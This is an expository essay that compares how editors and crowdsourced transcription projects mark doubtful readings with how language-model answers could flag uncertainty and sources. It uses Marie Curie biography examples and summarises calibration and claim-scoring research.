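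In one 111-word transcript, a checker changed "I" to "Q", "respects" to "reports" and "Brumbury" to "Bunbury". The checker also added a missing closing label and removed an "unclear" label from "S.P". The volunteer had read "S.P" correctly but marked it as doubtful, and seems to have left the three misread words unmarked. One page can't show how often this happens, and Causer and colleagues do not report how often words labelled "unclear" turned out to be wrong.

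The removal of that label also shows how the meaning of doubt has changed. A papyrologist's dot describes the ink and stays even when the context settles the word. In *Transcribe Bentham*, the label is more like a request for help. It is removed once someone more experienced has resolved the reading, so later readers do not learn that anyone was unsure.

The figure of one change in 89 words depends on what the checkers noticed. They read the volunteer's version alongside the manuscript, and a plausible misreading is easy to accept when it is already on the screen. Causer and colleagues call the checkers' approval an impressionistic and subjective judgement. Having a second expert transcribe the same pages without seeing the first version would give a better estimate of the remaining errors.

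### Several transcribers and a vote

Zooniverse projects usually ask several people to transcribe the same text independently, and software then combines their versions. Suppose three volunteers transcribe the invented line "Mr Bunbury reports the same", and each makes one mistake. The software splits each version at the spaces, lines up the words in columns and chooses the most common word in each column.

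| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer A | Mr | Bunbury | reports | the | some |
| Volunteer B | Mr | Brumbury | reports | the | same |
| Volunteer C | Mr | Bunbury | respects | the | same |
| Combined line | Mr | Bunbury | reports | the | same |
| Votes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The combined line is correct, although no volunteer typed it. Its consensus score is the number of votes divided by the number of words, or 12/5 = 2.4. The *Anti-Slavery Manuscripts* project, which used this method on letters at the Boston Public Library, treated a line as complete at a score of 3, so this one would stay open. If a fourth volunteer typed the line correctly, the score would rise to 17/5 = 3.4 and the software would close it.

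The method works because independent people tend to make different mistakes, and it fails when the software misaligns their words. *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, by Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, gives an example involving a crossed-out phrase. Three of four volunteers typed "I cannot think" and the fourth typed "I can not think". The software put the extra "not" in its own column, where it had one vote, and produced "I cannot not think". The line still scored 3.3 and counted as complete.

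Blickhan and colleagues deliberately kept words with few votes because filtering them out often removed words that belonged in the text, and a project team can delete an extra word more easily than it can notice a missing one. But averaging over the line hides how little support "not" had. It had one vote, while the other nine columns had three or four each. A reviewer who looked at the votes for each word would find the error at once, while one who looked only for lines with low scores might never open this one. The single score for the whole Curie sentence hid the wrong year in the same way.

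At the Missouri State Archives, two volunteers type each death certificate, and a disagreement in any field sends it to a third. If the third version matches neither, a staff member decides. *Mistakes We Make* (Brumfield, 2022) reports that about 65% of certificates match at the first comparison and about 15% reach staff. Brumfield estimates that with only one typist and no review, about one certificate in six would contain an error. However, double typing more than doubles the labour and cannot catch a mistake that both volunteers make.

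Volunteers' free-text transcriptions are harder to combine than answers entered in a form. In *A Decade of Reinventing Transcription on the Zooniverse Platform*, Van Hyning and Blickhan (2024) call this the platform's main difficulty with transcription. The software must first identify which volunteers were transcribing the same part of the page. When it then compares their words, differences in spelling and punctuation look like disagreement.

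*Shakespeare's World* let volunteers choose which fragments to transcribe. This reduced guessing, but Blickhan and colleagues say that the fragments proved difficult to combine once a large and varied group was producing them. Van Hyning and Wang (2024), in *The Shakespeare's World Crowdsourced Transcription Project Datasets*, count 203,389 valid submissions for 14,330 manuscripts, or about 14 per manuscript. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Shakespeare's World*, found that the original method of combining them had produced fewer successfully transcribed lines than expected. The *Anti-Slavery Manuscripts* project therefore asked for whole lines and hoped that volunteers would skip any line they could not read in full. Whole lines were easier to align, but a volunteer who could not read one word had to guess it or leave out the whole line.

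### Should transcribers see each other's work?

The same project tested whether it was better for volunteers to work independently. From January to September 2018, Zooniverse assigned logged-in volunteers to one of two versions of the site, both with the same 2,173 letters. In the independent version, volunteers couldn't see what others had typed. In the collaborative version, anyone after the first transcriber of a line could open the earlier readings and accept, edit or ignore them.

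| | Independent | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1,598 | 1,543 |
| Sessions | 5,532 | 6,015 |
| Submissions | 7,608 | 9,976 |
| Lines transcribed | 186,789 | 245,038 |

The collaborative group submitted 31% more work by these counts, though the paper's text gives 25%. That group finished all its letters by 22 October 2018, when the independent group was less than half done.

An expert transcribed five randomly chosen letters, totalling 19 pages. The collaborative text was closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the independent text was closer on four, and they tied on one. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.02. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of collaboration would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The two texts differed greatly in quality on three pages. On two of these, the software handled small, crowded lines poorly, and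 many independent volunteers had skipped the hardest passages. A technical fault had left the third page out of the independent data. Without those three pages, the p-value fell to 0.004.

The evidence is weaker than those values suggest, because pages of one letter share a writer and often the same volunteers, so 19 pages from five letters are not 19 independent tests. Visitors who did not log in also went only to the independent version and may have been less practised. Still, collaboration was much faster, and there is no sign that it made the text worse. Zooniverse closed the independent version of the project.

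The more important figure for using agreement as a measure of doubt is how often volunteers accepted an earlier reading. In the collaborative version, they opened the menu of earlier readings 110,734 times and accepted one unchanged 89,730 times, or 81%. Blickhan and colleagues infer that the first transcribers were usually right, but it could also mean that a plausible reading is hard to reject. Three matching readings in the independent version mean that three people each read the same word in the ink, while in the collaborative version one person may have read it and two others seen no reason to object. The experiment measured the quality of the final text, but not whether low agreement scores still pointed to the errors. Agreement among a language model's repeated answers is likewise informative only if the model produces each answer without seeing the others.

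Independent volunteers also discussed their work more, choosing the button that submits a letter and opens the discussion forum for 14% of their submissions, compared with 8% in the collaborative group. Blickhan and colleagues suggest that people working alone wanted the reassurance that the collaborative group got from seeing earlier readings. A forum post can explain a doubt far better than a label can, but it is not attached to the doubtful word in the transcript.

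The choice is still open, and *A Generalized Framework for Participatory Transcription* (Blickhan and Van Hyning, 2026) lists it among four common challenges for volunteer transcription projects. Zooniverse's *Getting Started* guide recommends two to five transcribers for each image, who typically work independently. It also tells project teams to publish the separate transcriptions along with the combined text, so that later researchers can see where the transcribers disagreed.

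### Fluent corrections to text that was right

Transcribers sometimes change a correct text because another word seems more likely. Brumfield sorted a thousand errors from the Missouri certificates and found that volunteers had typed "Belle" for the middle name "Bell" and "Annette" for the rarer "Annettie". Brumfield expected most of the errors to be of this kind, but they were spread fairly evenly over many types, including typing slips and reading from the wrong box.

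Language models, which choose words to fit the surrounding text, are especially prone to such changes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza, 2025) tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on images of modern and historical handwriting. The models did well on English and less well on French, German and Italian. They showed no significant ability to correct their own transcriptions when asked to check them. These models are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

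Libraries also use language models to correct text that older optical character recognition (OCR) software produced from scanned newspapers and books. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which four teams corrected 740 passages in English, French and German. The systems received the faulty text without the image, so they had to infer the original from the wording alone.

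The winning system came from the National Library of France and the company Mistral AI, who had trained their model further on historical documents. It cut the overall share of wrong characters from 2.26% to 0.50%. The gain depended heavily on how bad the text was to begin with:

| Test set | Wrong characters before | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|
| German books, scans heavily degraded | 5.46% | 0.82% |
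| English newspapers from an earlier contest | 2.60% | 0.44% |
| German books, scans not degraded | 0.40% | 0.29% |

When only four characters in a thousand are wrong, a system has few errors to fix among many correct words that it could damage. Ehrmann and colleagues call such damage over-correction, and they measured it with a second score. The score is the average of +1 for each passage the system improved, −1 for each it made worse and 0 for each whose error rate stayed the same. The winning system scored 0.90. Another team's model scored 0.36. If there were no ties, that model improved 68% of passages and made 32% worse.

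The two scores can conflict. One system based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 0.6 on the French passages, which means it helped far more often than it harmed. Yet it raised the overall share of wrong characters from 1.76% to 1.85%, because the harm in a minority of passages outweighed all the small repairs.

The same small model did much worse in another test. Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, used 15 documents from modern Spanish scholarship on the Visigoths. They extracted the text in five ways and had Qwen3-8B correct each result, telling it to keep the content exactly as it was. Accuracy fell every time. The best extraction tool got 98.7% of characters right by itself and 82.8% after correction. On clean scans, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.7%. The model must have dropped,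 added or rewritten whole stretches of text, because changing a few spellings could not cause a loss that large.

This was one small model with one prompt, and the competition shows that a specially trained model can do far better. But both produce clean prose that doesn't show what the model changed. The British Library's team asked its models to list the errors they found, with a confidence level for each, but used the list only for later analysis. The winning team had a model flag suspicious corrections and try again, up to three times, which reduced the share of flagged outputs from 42% to 6%. Readers would find both the error lists and the flags useful, particularly the flags on the remaining 6%.

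### Ranked restorations from Ithaca and Aeneas

Software that fills gaps can also show its alternatives. Ithaca, which Google DeepMind developed with university partners, restores damaged Greek inscriptions. The user marks where letters are missing, and Ithaca returns a list of up to twenty restorations with a probability for each. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and Attributing Ancient Texts Using Deep Neural Networks*, tested it by hiding letters in known inscriptions. The first suggestion was right 62% of the time, and the correct text was in the list 78% of the time. Historians were right 25% of the time on their own and 72% of the time when they could consult the list.

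The historians therefore did better with the list than if they had always taken Ithaca's first suggestion. They could choose a lower-ranked candidate when the top one did not suit the inscription. Readers given a single restoration printed as plain text, like Mommsen's *potitus*, have no other candidates to choose from.

Aeneas, a later system for Latin, also retrieves similar inscriptions so that historians can check its suggestions against parallels. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks*, report that the correct text was among its top twenty suggestions 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten letters, and 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. In a trial with 23 historians, the parallels were a useful starting point in 90% of cases and raised the historians' confidence by 44%. Restorations were best when historians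 and Aeneas worked together. For the *Res Gestae*, Aeneas gave a spread of probabilities rather than a single date, with a small peak in the last decade BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE, which matches a disagreement among scholars.

The researchers knew the hidden letters in these tests, but a real gap may contain a name or phrase with no parallel. The accuracy figures also do not show whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Higher confidence is good only if the historian's judgement has improved as much.

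### How marks disappear from training data

Transcripts by volunteers and staff also serve as training data for handwriting recognition software, which learns from images of lines paired with the text it should produce. The American Philosophical Society tells its transcribers that its models cannot accommodate uncertainty. Transcribers who cannot work out a passage put it in curly braces, and a supervisor checks it and may exclude it from training. Staff and interns, however, must not use the braces. They type their best guess in the transcript and record the problem in a separate log.

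Suppose a name in a letter could be either Bunbury or Brumbury. If an intern types "Bunbury" and notes the doubt in the log, the training text contains "Bunbury" with no sign of doubt. If another transcriber types "{Bunbury}" and the supervisor agrees with the reading, the braces have to come off before training, so the doubt is again unmarked. If the supervisor cannot decide and excludes the passage, the model is not trained on that piece of difficult handwriting. The model gets no example of a doubtful reading marked as doubtful in any of these cases. Marks for illegible characters can stay in the training text, because the underscores in brackets are part of the transcript.

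The society's rule makes sense for its purpose, because a model that learned from inconsistent braces might insert them at random, and a supervisor with the log can still find every problem. But people who reuse the transcripts usually don't get the log. A developer who later trains a language model on the transcripts will have thousands of pages in which the guesses look as certain as the other words.

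Scoring can remove marks too. Blickhan and colleagues deleted all labels before comparing volunteers' transcripts with the expert's, because a single "[underline]" that appeared in only one version would count as 11 wrong characters. They suggest replacing each label with one special character in future comparisons to reduce this penalty. Ehrmann and colleagues converted punctuation to spaces before scoring because they wanted to measure how well people could search the text. Under that rule, "Bunbury" and "[Bunbury?]" get the same score, so marking a doubtful correction would not have affected a team's result.

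Projects that keep every volunteer's version can identify doubtful words even when no volunteer marked them. If two of three people read "Bunbury" and one read "Brumbury", a developer can use the votes to mark the word as uncertain. Van Hyning and Wang have published the individual transcriptions from *Shakespeare's World* and suggest handwriting recognition as one use for them. If a project keeps only the combined text, nobody can recover the disagreement without asking people to read the pages again.

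## Choosing a set of marks for model answers

A developer who wants marks in a model's answers must first decide what the marks will describe. A mark can show what supports a claim, such as a document the user supplied, or how likely the claim is to be true. Readers easily confuse the two, as they do with the papyrologist's dot, so digital editors record them separately. EpiDoc, for example, uses "unclear" and "cert". TEI's *att.editLike*, a group of attributes for editors' interventions, has one field for certainty and another for the kind of evidence, which can be internal, external or conjecture. A later release allows several kinds of evidence at once.

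A model may find a claim in a supplied document, recall it from training or infer it from other claims. Each kind of support can go with high or low confidence. For example, a document may contain a misprint, while the model may recall Curie's birthplace with near certainty.

Two recent proposals handle this differently, and neither reports any tests. A 2026 blog post, *Leiden Conventions for LLM Output*, proposes transferring the editors' signs almost one to one. It would use plain text for words retrieved verbatim from a source, square brackets for inferences, underdots for low confidence, dashes for known gaps and double brackets for filtered content. This scheme mixes the support for a statement with the model's confidence in it. None of the five signs fits Curie's profession, which a model recalls reliably without any document.

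*Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, 2026) proposes labels that show only what supports each assertion. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual has submitted to the internet's standards body, and it has no official standing. Each assertion gets one of eight labels, such as "substrate.grep" for text found by searching files. The label "unverified-inference" means that the model consulted no outside source that supports the assertion, and Morrison stresses that this is "not a confidence score". Such labels could help a program decide whether to act on an answer, but they would not help a reader of the Curie biography, because the model recalled every date in it, so 1867 and 1901 would have the same label.

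### Rival readings and gaps

Editors put rival readings in the apparatus, but a chatbot's answer has none, so a second candidate has to go in the sentence, as in "1903 or 1901". Suppose a model gives 1903 in seven runs out of ten and 1901 in the other three. If one of those years is correct, showing both means that every user sees it. This works for two candidates, or perhaps three. If ten runs produce six different years, a vaguer date would be easier to read and nearly as informative. The order of the candidates also needs a fixed meaning, such as the most likely first, because readers will probably assume that it has one.

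A mark for a gap of known size is useful in lists. A model that remembers only some of the people who signed a treaty could add "two further signatories, names not recalled", so the reader knows how many names to look for. An editor can measure the hole in a papyrus, but the model recalls the number "two" the same way it recalls names and dates, so the number may be wrong too.

### One biography, marked two ways

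Suppose a user supplies a museum leaflet that mentions Curie's birth in Warsaw in 1867 and her studies in Paris. The user asks for a short biography that also says how old she was when she won the prize and who shared it. The following set covers all the cases discussed so far:

| In the answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No sign | The model recalls this and has no particular doubt about it |
| § after the words | The supplied document states this |
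| ∴ after the words | This follows from other claims in the answer |
| ? after the words | This is more likely to be false than an unmarked claim |
| "A or B" | Two candidates, the likelier one first |
| Words in square brackets | Something is missing, and the words describe how much |

With these signs, the answer might read:

> Marie Curie was a physicist, born in Warsaw§ in 1867§. She studied in Paris§ and married Pierre Curie in 1895. Together they discovered radium. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and [one other person, name not recalled] in 1903 or 1901?, the year she turned 36 or 34∴. She died in 1934.

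With a single sign for "uncertain", it might read:

> Marie Curie was a physicist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She studied in Paris and married Pierre Curie in 1895. Together they discovered radium. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901?, the year she turned 34?, with Pierre Curie and one other person?. She died in 1934.

| | Full set | Single sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prize year | Two years to choose between, one of them correct | 1901 is doubtful, with no alternative |
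| Age | Depends on the prize year, so one search settles both | Looks like a separate doubt |
| Third winner | There was one, but the model cannot name them | Unclear whether the doubt is about the name or about whether this person existed |
| Birth and studies | The reader can check them in the leaflet | Look the same as recalled claims |

The second version still directs the reader to the three weak places, which is most of the practical benefit, and anyone can understand it without a key. The first version gives more help at each place, but it also gives the model more to get wrong. It asserts that the leaflet has the year 1867, that 1903 is likelier than 1901, and that exactly one person is missing from the list. (That is correct: the third winner was Henri Becquerel.)

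Because § and ? describe different things, they can appear together. "1867§?" would mean that the leaflet gives 1867 but may be wrong. A single scale from "sourced" to "doubtful" could not show both.

### What the reader can check

When a model recalls a date, the reader can't check it against an original, as they could check an edited inscription against the stone or a photograph. The model's activations can't serve as the original, because they don't contain a damaged copy of the date that someone could reread more closely. The reader can only look up the date elsewhere, so the editorial analogy fails in this respect for most of what a model produces from memory.

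Asking the model to explain its doubt doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation is more generated text. A model might write that "sources disagree about the year" when it has consulted no sources. Even a simple report of where an answer came from may be wrong. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France. After each answer, they asked the model whether it had used the document or its own knowledge. In most runs the model answered "context" if the document contained the answer and "knowledge" if the document was irrelevant, as expected.

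The researchers then altered the models' cache, the stored results of processing earlier text, which a model uses as it continues writing. Once a model had answered, deleting or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed its report. The researchers also replaced the part for the question and answer with the same part from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report then matched the run that the replacement came from. For example, a model given an irrelevant document reported that its answer, "Paris", had come from the document.

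The experiment suggests that such reports depend on a trace left while the model was answering, which is better than an explanation invented afterwards. But the trace may record only that a suitable document was available, not that the model used it, and Afendulev and colleagues leave this open. Nor do they establish how accurate the reports are in general. Nobody tampers with the cache in normal use, so the experiment does not show that the reports are usually false.

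The difference matters when the document and the model's memory agree. The answer is then the same whichever one the model used, and *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) argues that nobody can tell which it was from the text alone. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing tools for tracing an answer to its source were close to chance at separating the two. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six Gemma 3 and Llama models, the models' own reports of where an item had come from were almost perfect within a single trial, but the pattern of errors changed after a delay.

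The § sign should therefore mean "the document states this", not "the model took this from the document". A reader can check the first by opening the leaflet but cannot check the second. The ∴ sign is also safe to use if it means only that the claim follows from others in the answer, because the reader can check that by redoing the subtraction.

The analogy holds better for answers that come with documents or web citations, as many now do, because these give the reader an object to inspect, much like the stone. A citation is another claim that may be false, but the reader can check it, and some systems make the check quick by pointing to the exact characters in the source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked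 and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the cited claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

As the limit on search steps rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have since had successors. The scoring was also strict, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. Even so, a system should compare the claim with the cited source before it prints §, rather than rely on the presence of a link.

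### Phrases, numbers and tags

The same doubt about the prize year can take several forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Hedging phrase | She probably shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901 and died in 1934. |
| Number after the sentence | She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901 and died in 1934. (60%) |
| Tag around the span | She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in `<doubt p="0.6">1901</doubt>` and died in 1934. |

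The phrase reads naturally, survives copying and needs no special software. But "probably" could apply to the prize, to the sharing or to the year. A writer can fix this by moving the word, as in "in 1901, probably", though this soon becomes clumsy if a sentence has several doubts. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) took the phrase from a fixed table that assigned one to each band of confidence. They either wove the phrase into the answer or added it afterwards.

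A number after the sentence, the form the LoVeC training method uses, is easy for a program to read and score. But it applies to every claim in the sentence, so here it also casts doubt on the year of Curie's death, which is correct.

A tag shows where the span begins and ends, while the question mark in the worked example shows only where it ends. As in digital editions, software can display the same tag as a question mark, a colour or nothing, and a developer can change the display without retraining the model. But in plain text, the tag either disappears or clutters the answer.

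Models use few of the numbers on a confidence scale, so numbers may add less precision over phrases than they appear to. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

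Dai and Wang found that when models rated their confidence in an answer, a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100, and 0 to 5 was the worst. They used a ratio that is 1 when the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's performance on the task would allow. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 on 0 to 5, 0.95 on 0 to 20 and 0.92 on 0 to 100. These were ratings of whole answers, so the best scale for single dates may differ. A model can rate a claim from 0 to 20 without readers having to learn 21 different signs, because the software can print a question mark whenever the rating is below a chosen value.

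### What "very likely" means to models and to people

Hedging phrases are vague even between people. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on verbal uncertainty, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

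When asked directly, language models give these words meanings similar to the ones people give them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give each of 11 phrases a number from 0 to 100, and compared the results with averages from older studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Apart from fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain", the models' numbers were generally somewhat higher. A reader may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model would give for it.

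In a second test, each model turned a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turned the phrase back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four small models did worse than that.

But a model can define a phrase well and still use it badly. In *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings for 115 phrases, averaging 336 per phrase. They then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and hedge where appropriate. An algorithm gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct.

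| Phrase | Human rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| sure | 0.83 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Going by these values, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The exact figures may be unreliable, though, because GPT-4o probably wasn't wrong every time it wrote "likely" on exam questions. The zero probably reflects few examples or the way the algorithm scales its values. The algorithm also moves the values of similarly worded phrases closer together, which could bring "likely" closer to "unlikely". The result is good evidence that a table of human meanings does not fit this model's usage, but weak evidence of how often any particular phrase goes with a correct answer.

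A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, so that "perhaps" always stands for the same level of confidence. Developers could then translate its phrases into confidence levels. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured confidence in each sentence by self-consistency and defined the value of a phrase as the average confidence of the sentences containing it.

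These values were fairly stable within one dataset. When a phrase's value came from GPT-5's answers to some of the questions, it differed by an average of 0.11 from the confidence of new sentences with that phrase. The average difference rose to 0.26 when the new sentences came from a different dataset. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but that model's phrases all had similar values, so there was less room for error. Most models' phrases also had similar values, although the confidence of their individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1.

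For most of the models, the distinction between hedging and not hedging was dependable, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" added little. Liu and Cohan compared how each model ranked its phrases on different datasets, and they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means identical order. Without the unhedged case, the correlation fell to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. One small model showed no drop.

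This favours a single degree of doubt if the model chooses the words itself. The model may also fail to hedge at all. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that without special instructions, models often gave decisive answers even when very uncertain, and that asking them to express doubt helped only partly. Having software add the sign, based on a separate score for each span, would avoid both problems and could support more than one degree of doubt if the score is good enough.

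### The cost of more signs

US intelligence agencies have tried a larger set. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines seven degrees of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgement, often as high, moderate or low, based on the evidence and reasoning behind it. The two scales allow 21 combinations, but to prevent confusion, analysts may not use both scales in the same sentence.

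Years of revised guidance failed to settle what a confidence level means, according to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024. Most agencies agreed on the three levels but not on the criteria for choosing one. Senior readers did not understand statements that combined the two scales, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. Part of the problem is that the scales overlap, since poor evidence is a reason to lower both. As an example of a nonsensical result, the paper gives a forecast, made with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. The paper reports no experiment, but it is an internal critique by people who had seen the system in daily use.

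The same could happen with § and ?. A developer would have to specify whether a claim from an unreliable document gets one sign or both, and people labelling examples would have to follow that rule every time. Papyrologists did not use even a single sign, the dot, consistently. Short lists of labels can also cause errors. Under Morrison's draft, programs should treat any label outside its list of eight as "unverified-inference". The draft defines "decayed-to-uncertainty", for evidence that has become too old, in a separate section but leaves it off the list. A program that followed the rule literally would therefore treat this label as "unverified-inference" and lose the distinction between the two.

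More degrees of confidence also require more testing. Three kinds of support and two degrees of confidence make six combinations, while seven degrees make 21. To test each combination on 100 checked claims, a developer would need 600 claims with two degrees and 2,100 with seven, and many more in practice because some combinations are rare.

Ordinary English can replace several of the signs. "1903 or 1901" and "one other person, whose name I don't recall" need no key, and "which would make her 36 or 34" expresses the inference as well as ∴ does. The signs still needed are ? for doubtful claims and, when the user has supplied a document, § or a link to the passage. Experiments with readers would be needed to show whether a second degree of doubt is worth adding.

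## Finding the doubtful spans and scoring them

Software that prints a question mark after "1901" needs the position of those four characters in the answer and a score for the claim they express. Researchers get both in several ways, which differ in the resources they need and in what the score means.

### Tokens, sentences and claims

Single tokens are too small a unit to score, because even "was" and "a" get scores and a correct word like "physicist" can look doubtful. Rare words cause a worse problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that "born in 1879 in Ulm" is an improbable string of tokens even when it is true, so a method that relies on improbability will tend to flag correct dates and names.

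Whole sentences are too large to mark as uncertain. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, counted about five claims per sentence in answers from five models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote biographies, 72% of its claims were true, but only 46% of its sentences were, because one false claim makes a sentence false. A perfect sentence-level system would therefore mark 54% of the sentences to warn about 28% of the claims. Errors were also harder to detect by sentence, with a best AUROC in any of their tests of 0.72, compared with 0.80 for claims.

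Claims can also share words. "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901" contains three claims: that she shared a prize, that it was for physics and that the year was 1901. The claim about the year makes no sense without the words "Nobel Prize". Zhang and colleagues tried a standard tagger that gives each token a single label and so cannot represent overlaps. Its F1 score was 0.079 out of a perfect 1. F1 combines the share of proposed spans that are right with the share of real spans found.

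### Splitting an answer and finding the words again

Most systems use a language model to split the text. It rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, replacing pronouns with names so that each statement can stand alone. Here is one way to split "She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901 and died in 1934", with character positions counted from the start of the sentence:

| Claim | Words to mark if it is doubtful | Characters |
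|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize in Physics | shared the Nobel Prize in Physics | 5–37 |
| Marie Curie received that prize in 1901 | 1901 | 42–45 |
| Marie Curie died in 1934 | 1934 | 59–62 |

The middle column follows a simple rule: mark the words that would have to change if the claim were false.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets two main conditions for a good claim. The claim must be true whenever the source text is true, and a reader who sees only the claim must be able to understand it as it was meant in context. The paper does not require claims to be as small as possible, because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting them. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

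*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the same text gets a different factuality score if it is split into a different number of claims. The Curie biography has nine true claims out of ten, or 90%. If a splitter turned the wrong year into three false claims, the score would be nine out of twelve, or 75%. Splitters also transfer badly between subjects. *MedScore* (2025) reports that FActScore, a popular tool first used on biographies, cut medical answers so finely that 81.3% of the claims were faulty. Another tool, VeriScore, produced better claims but left out many facts that needed checking.

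Rewriting also breaks the link to the text, since "Marie Curie received that prize in 1901" appears nowhere in the answer. Zhang and colleagues have the splitter return character positions with each claim. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) adds a separate step that matches each claim to its words in the original sentence and drops claims that have no match. Dropping them is reasonable when building a test set, but in a product, a dropped claim would look the same as one the system scored as certain.

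Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoid the rewriting by looking for names, dates, citations and similar items, which have clear boundaries in the text. But a sentence can be false without containing an invented item. "Pierre Curie was born in Warsaw" is false, for example, though the man and the city are both real. Their labelling system sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, which makes it less clear what counts as an item.

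### Sources of a score

**Token probabilities.** The score that takes the least computation is the average or maximum uncertainty over a span's tokens. It requires the token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. *U-Space* (2026) explains that claim-conditioned probability tries to separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording by focusing on the tokens that carry meaning and their likely alternatives. Replacing "1901" with "1903" would change the claim, so the probability of "1903" should count as doubt, while replacing "physicist" with "scientist" would change little.

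The correction helps only slightly. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) tested it on biographies from five open models and found an average AUROC of 0.65, against 0.62 for a plain probability measure. Agreement between repeated answers reached 0.85 on the same models.

A system can ask the model how confident it is or whether a claim is true. This takes a short extra query, but the replies are often too confident. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, to judge its own claims, it favoured "True" for 93.8% of them. The probability it gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.526, barely better than guessing.

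**Agreement across samples.** The system generates several more answers to the same question and checks each claim against them, much as Zooniverse compares volunteers' transcripts. In the version Bouchard and colleagues recommend, a small classifier estimates the probability that each new answer supports the claim, and the average of these probabilities is the claim's confidence score. For the claim "the year was 1901", probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 across five new answers give a score of 2.0 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

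Bouchard and colleagues compared this simple average with more elaborate methods on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The simple average had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.79, which was the best or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Going beyond five extra answers brought almost no further improvement. The models' stated confidence in each claim did worse than the average.

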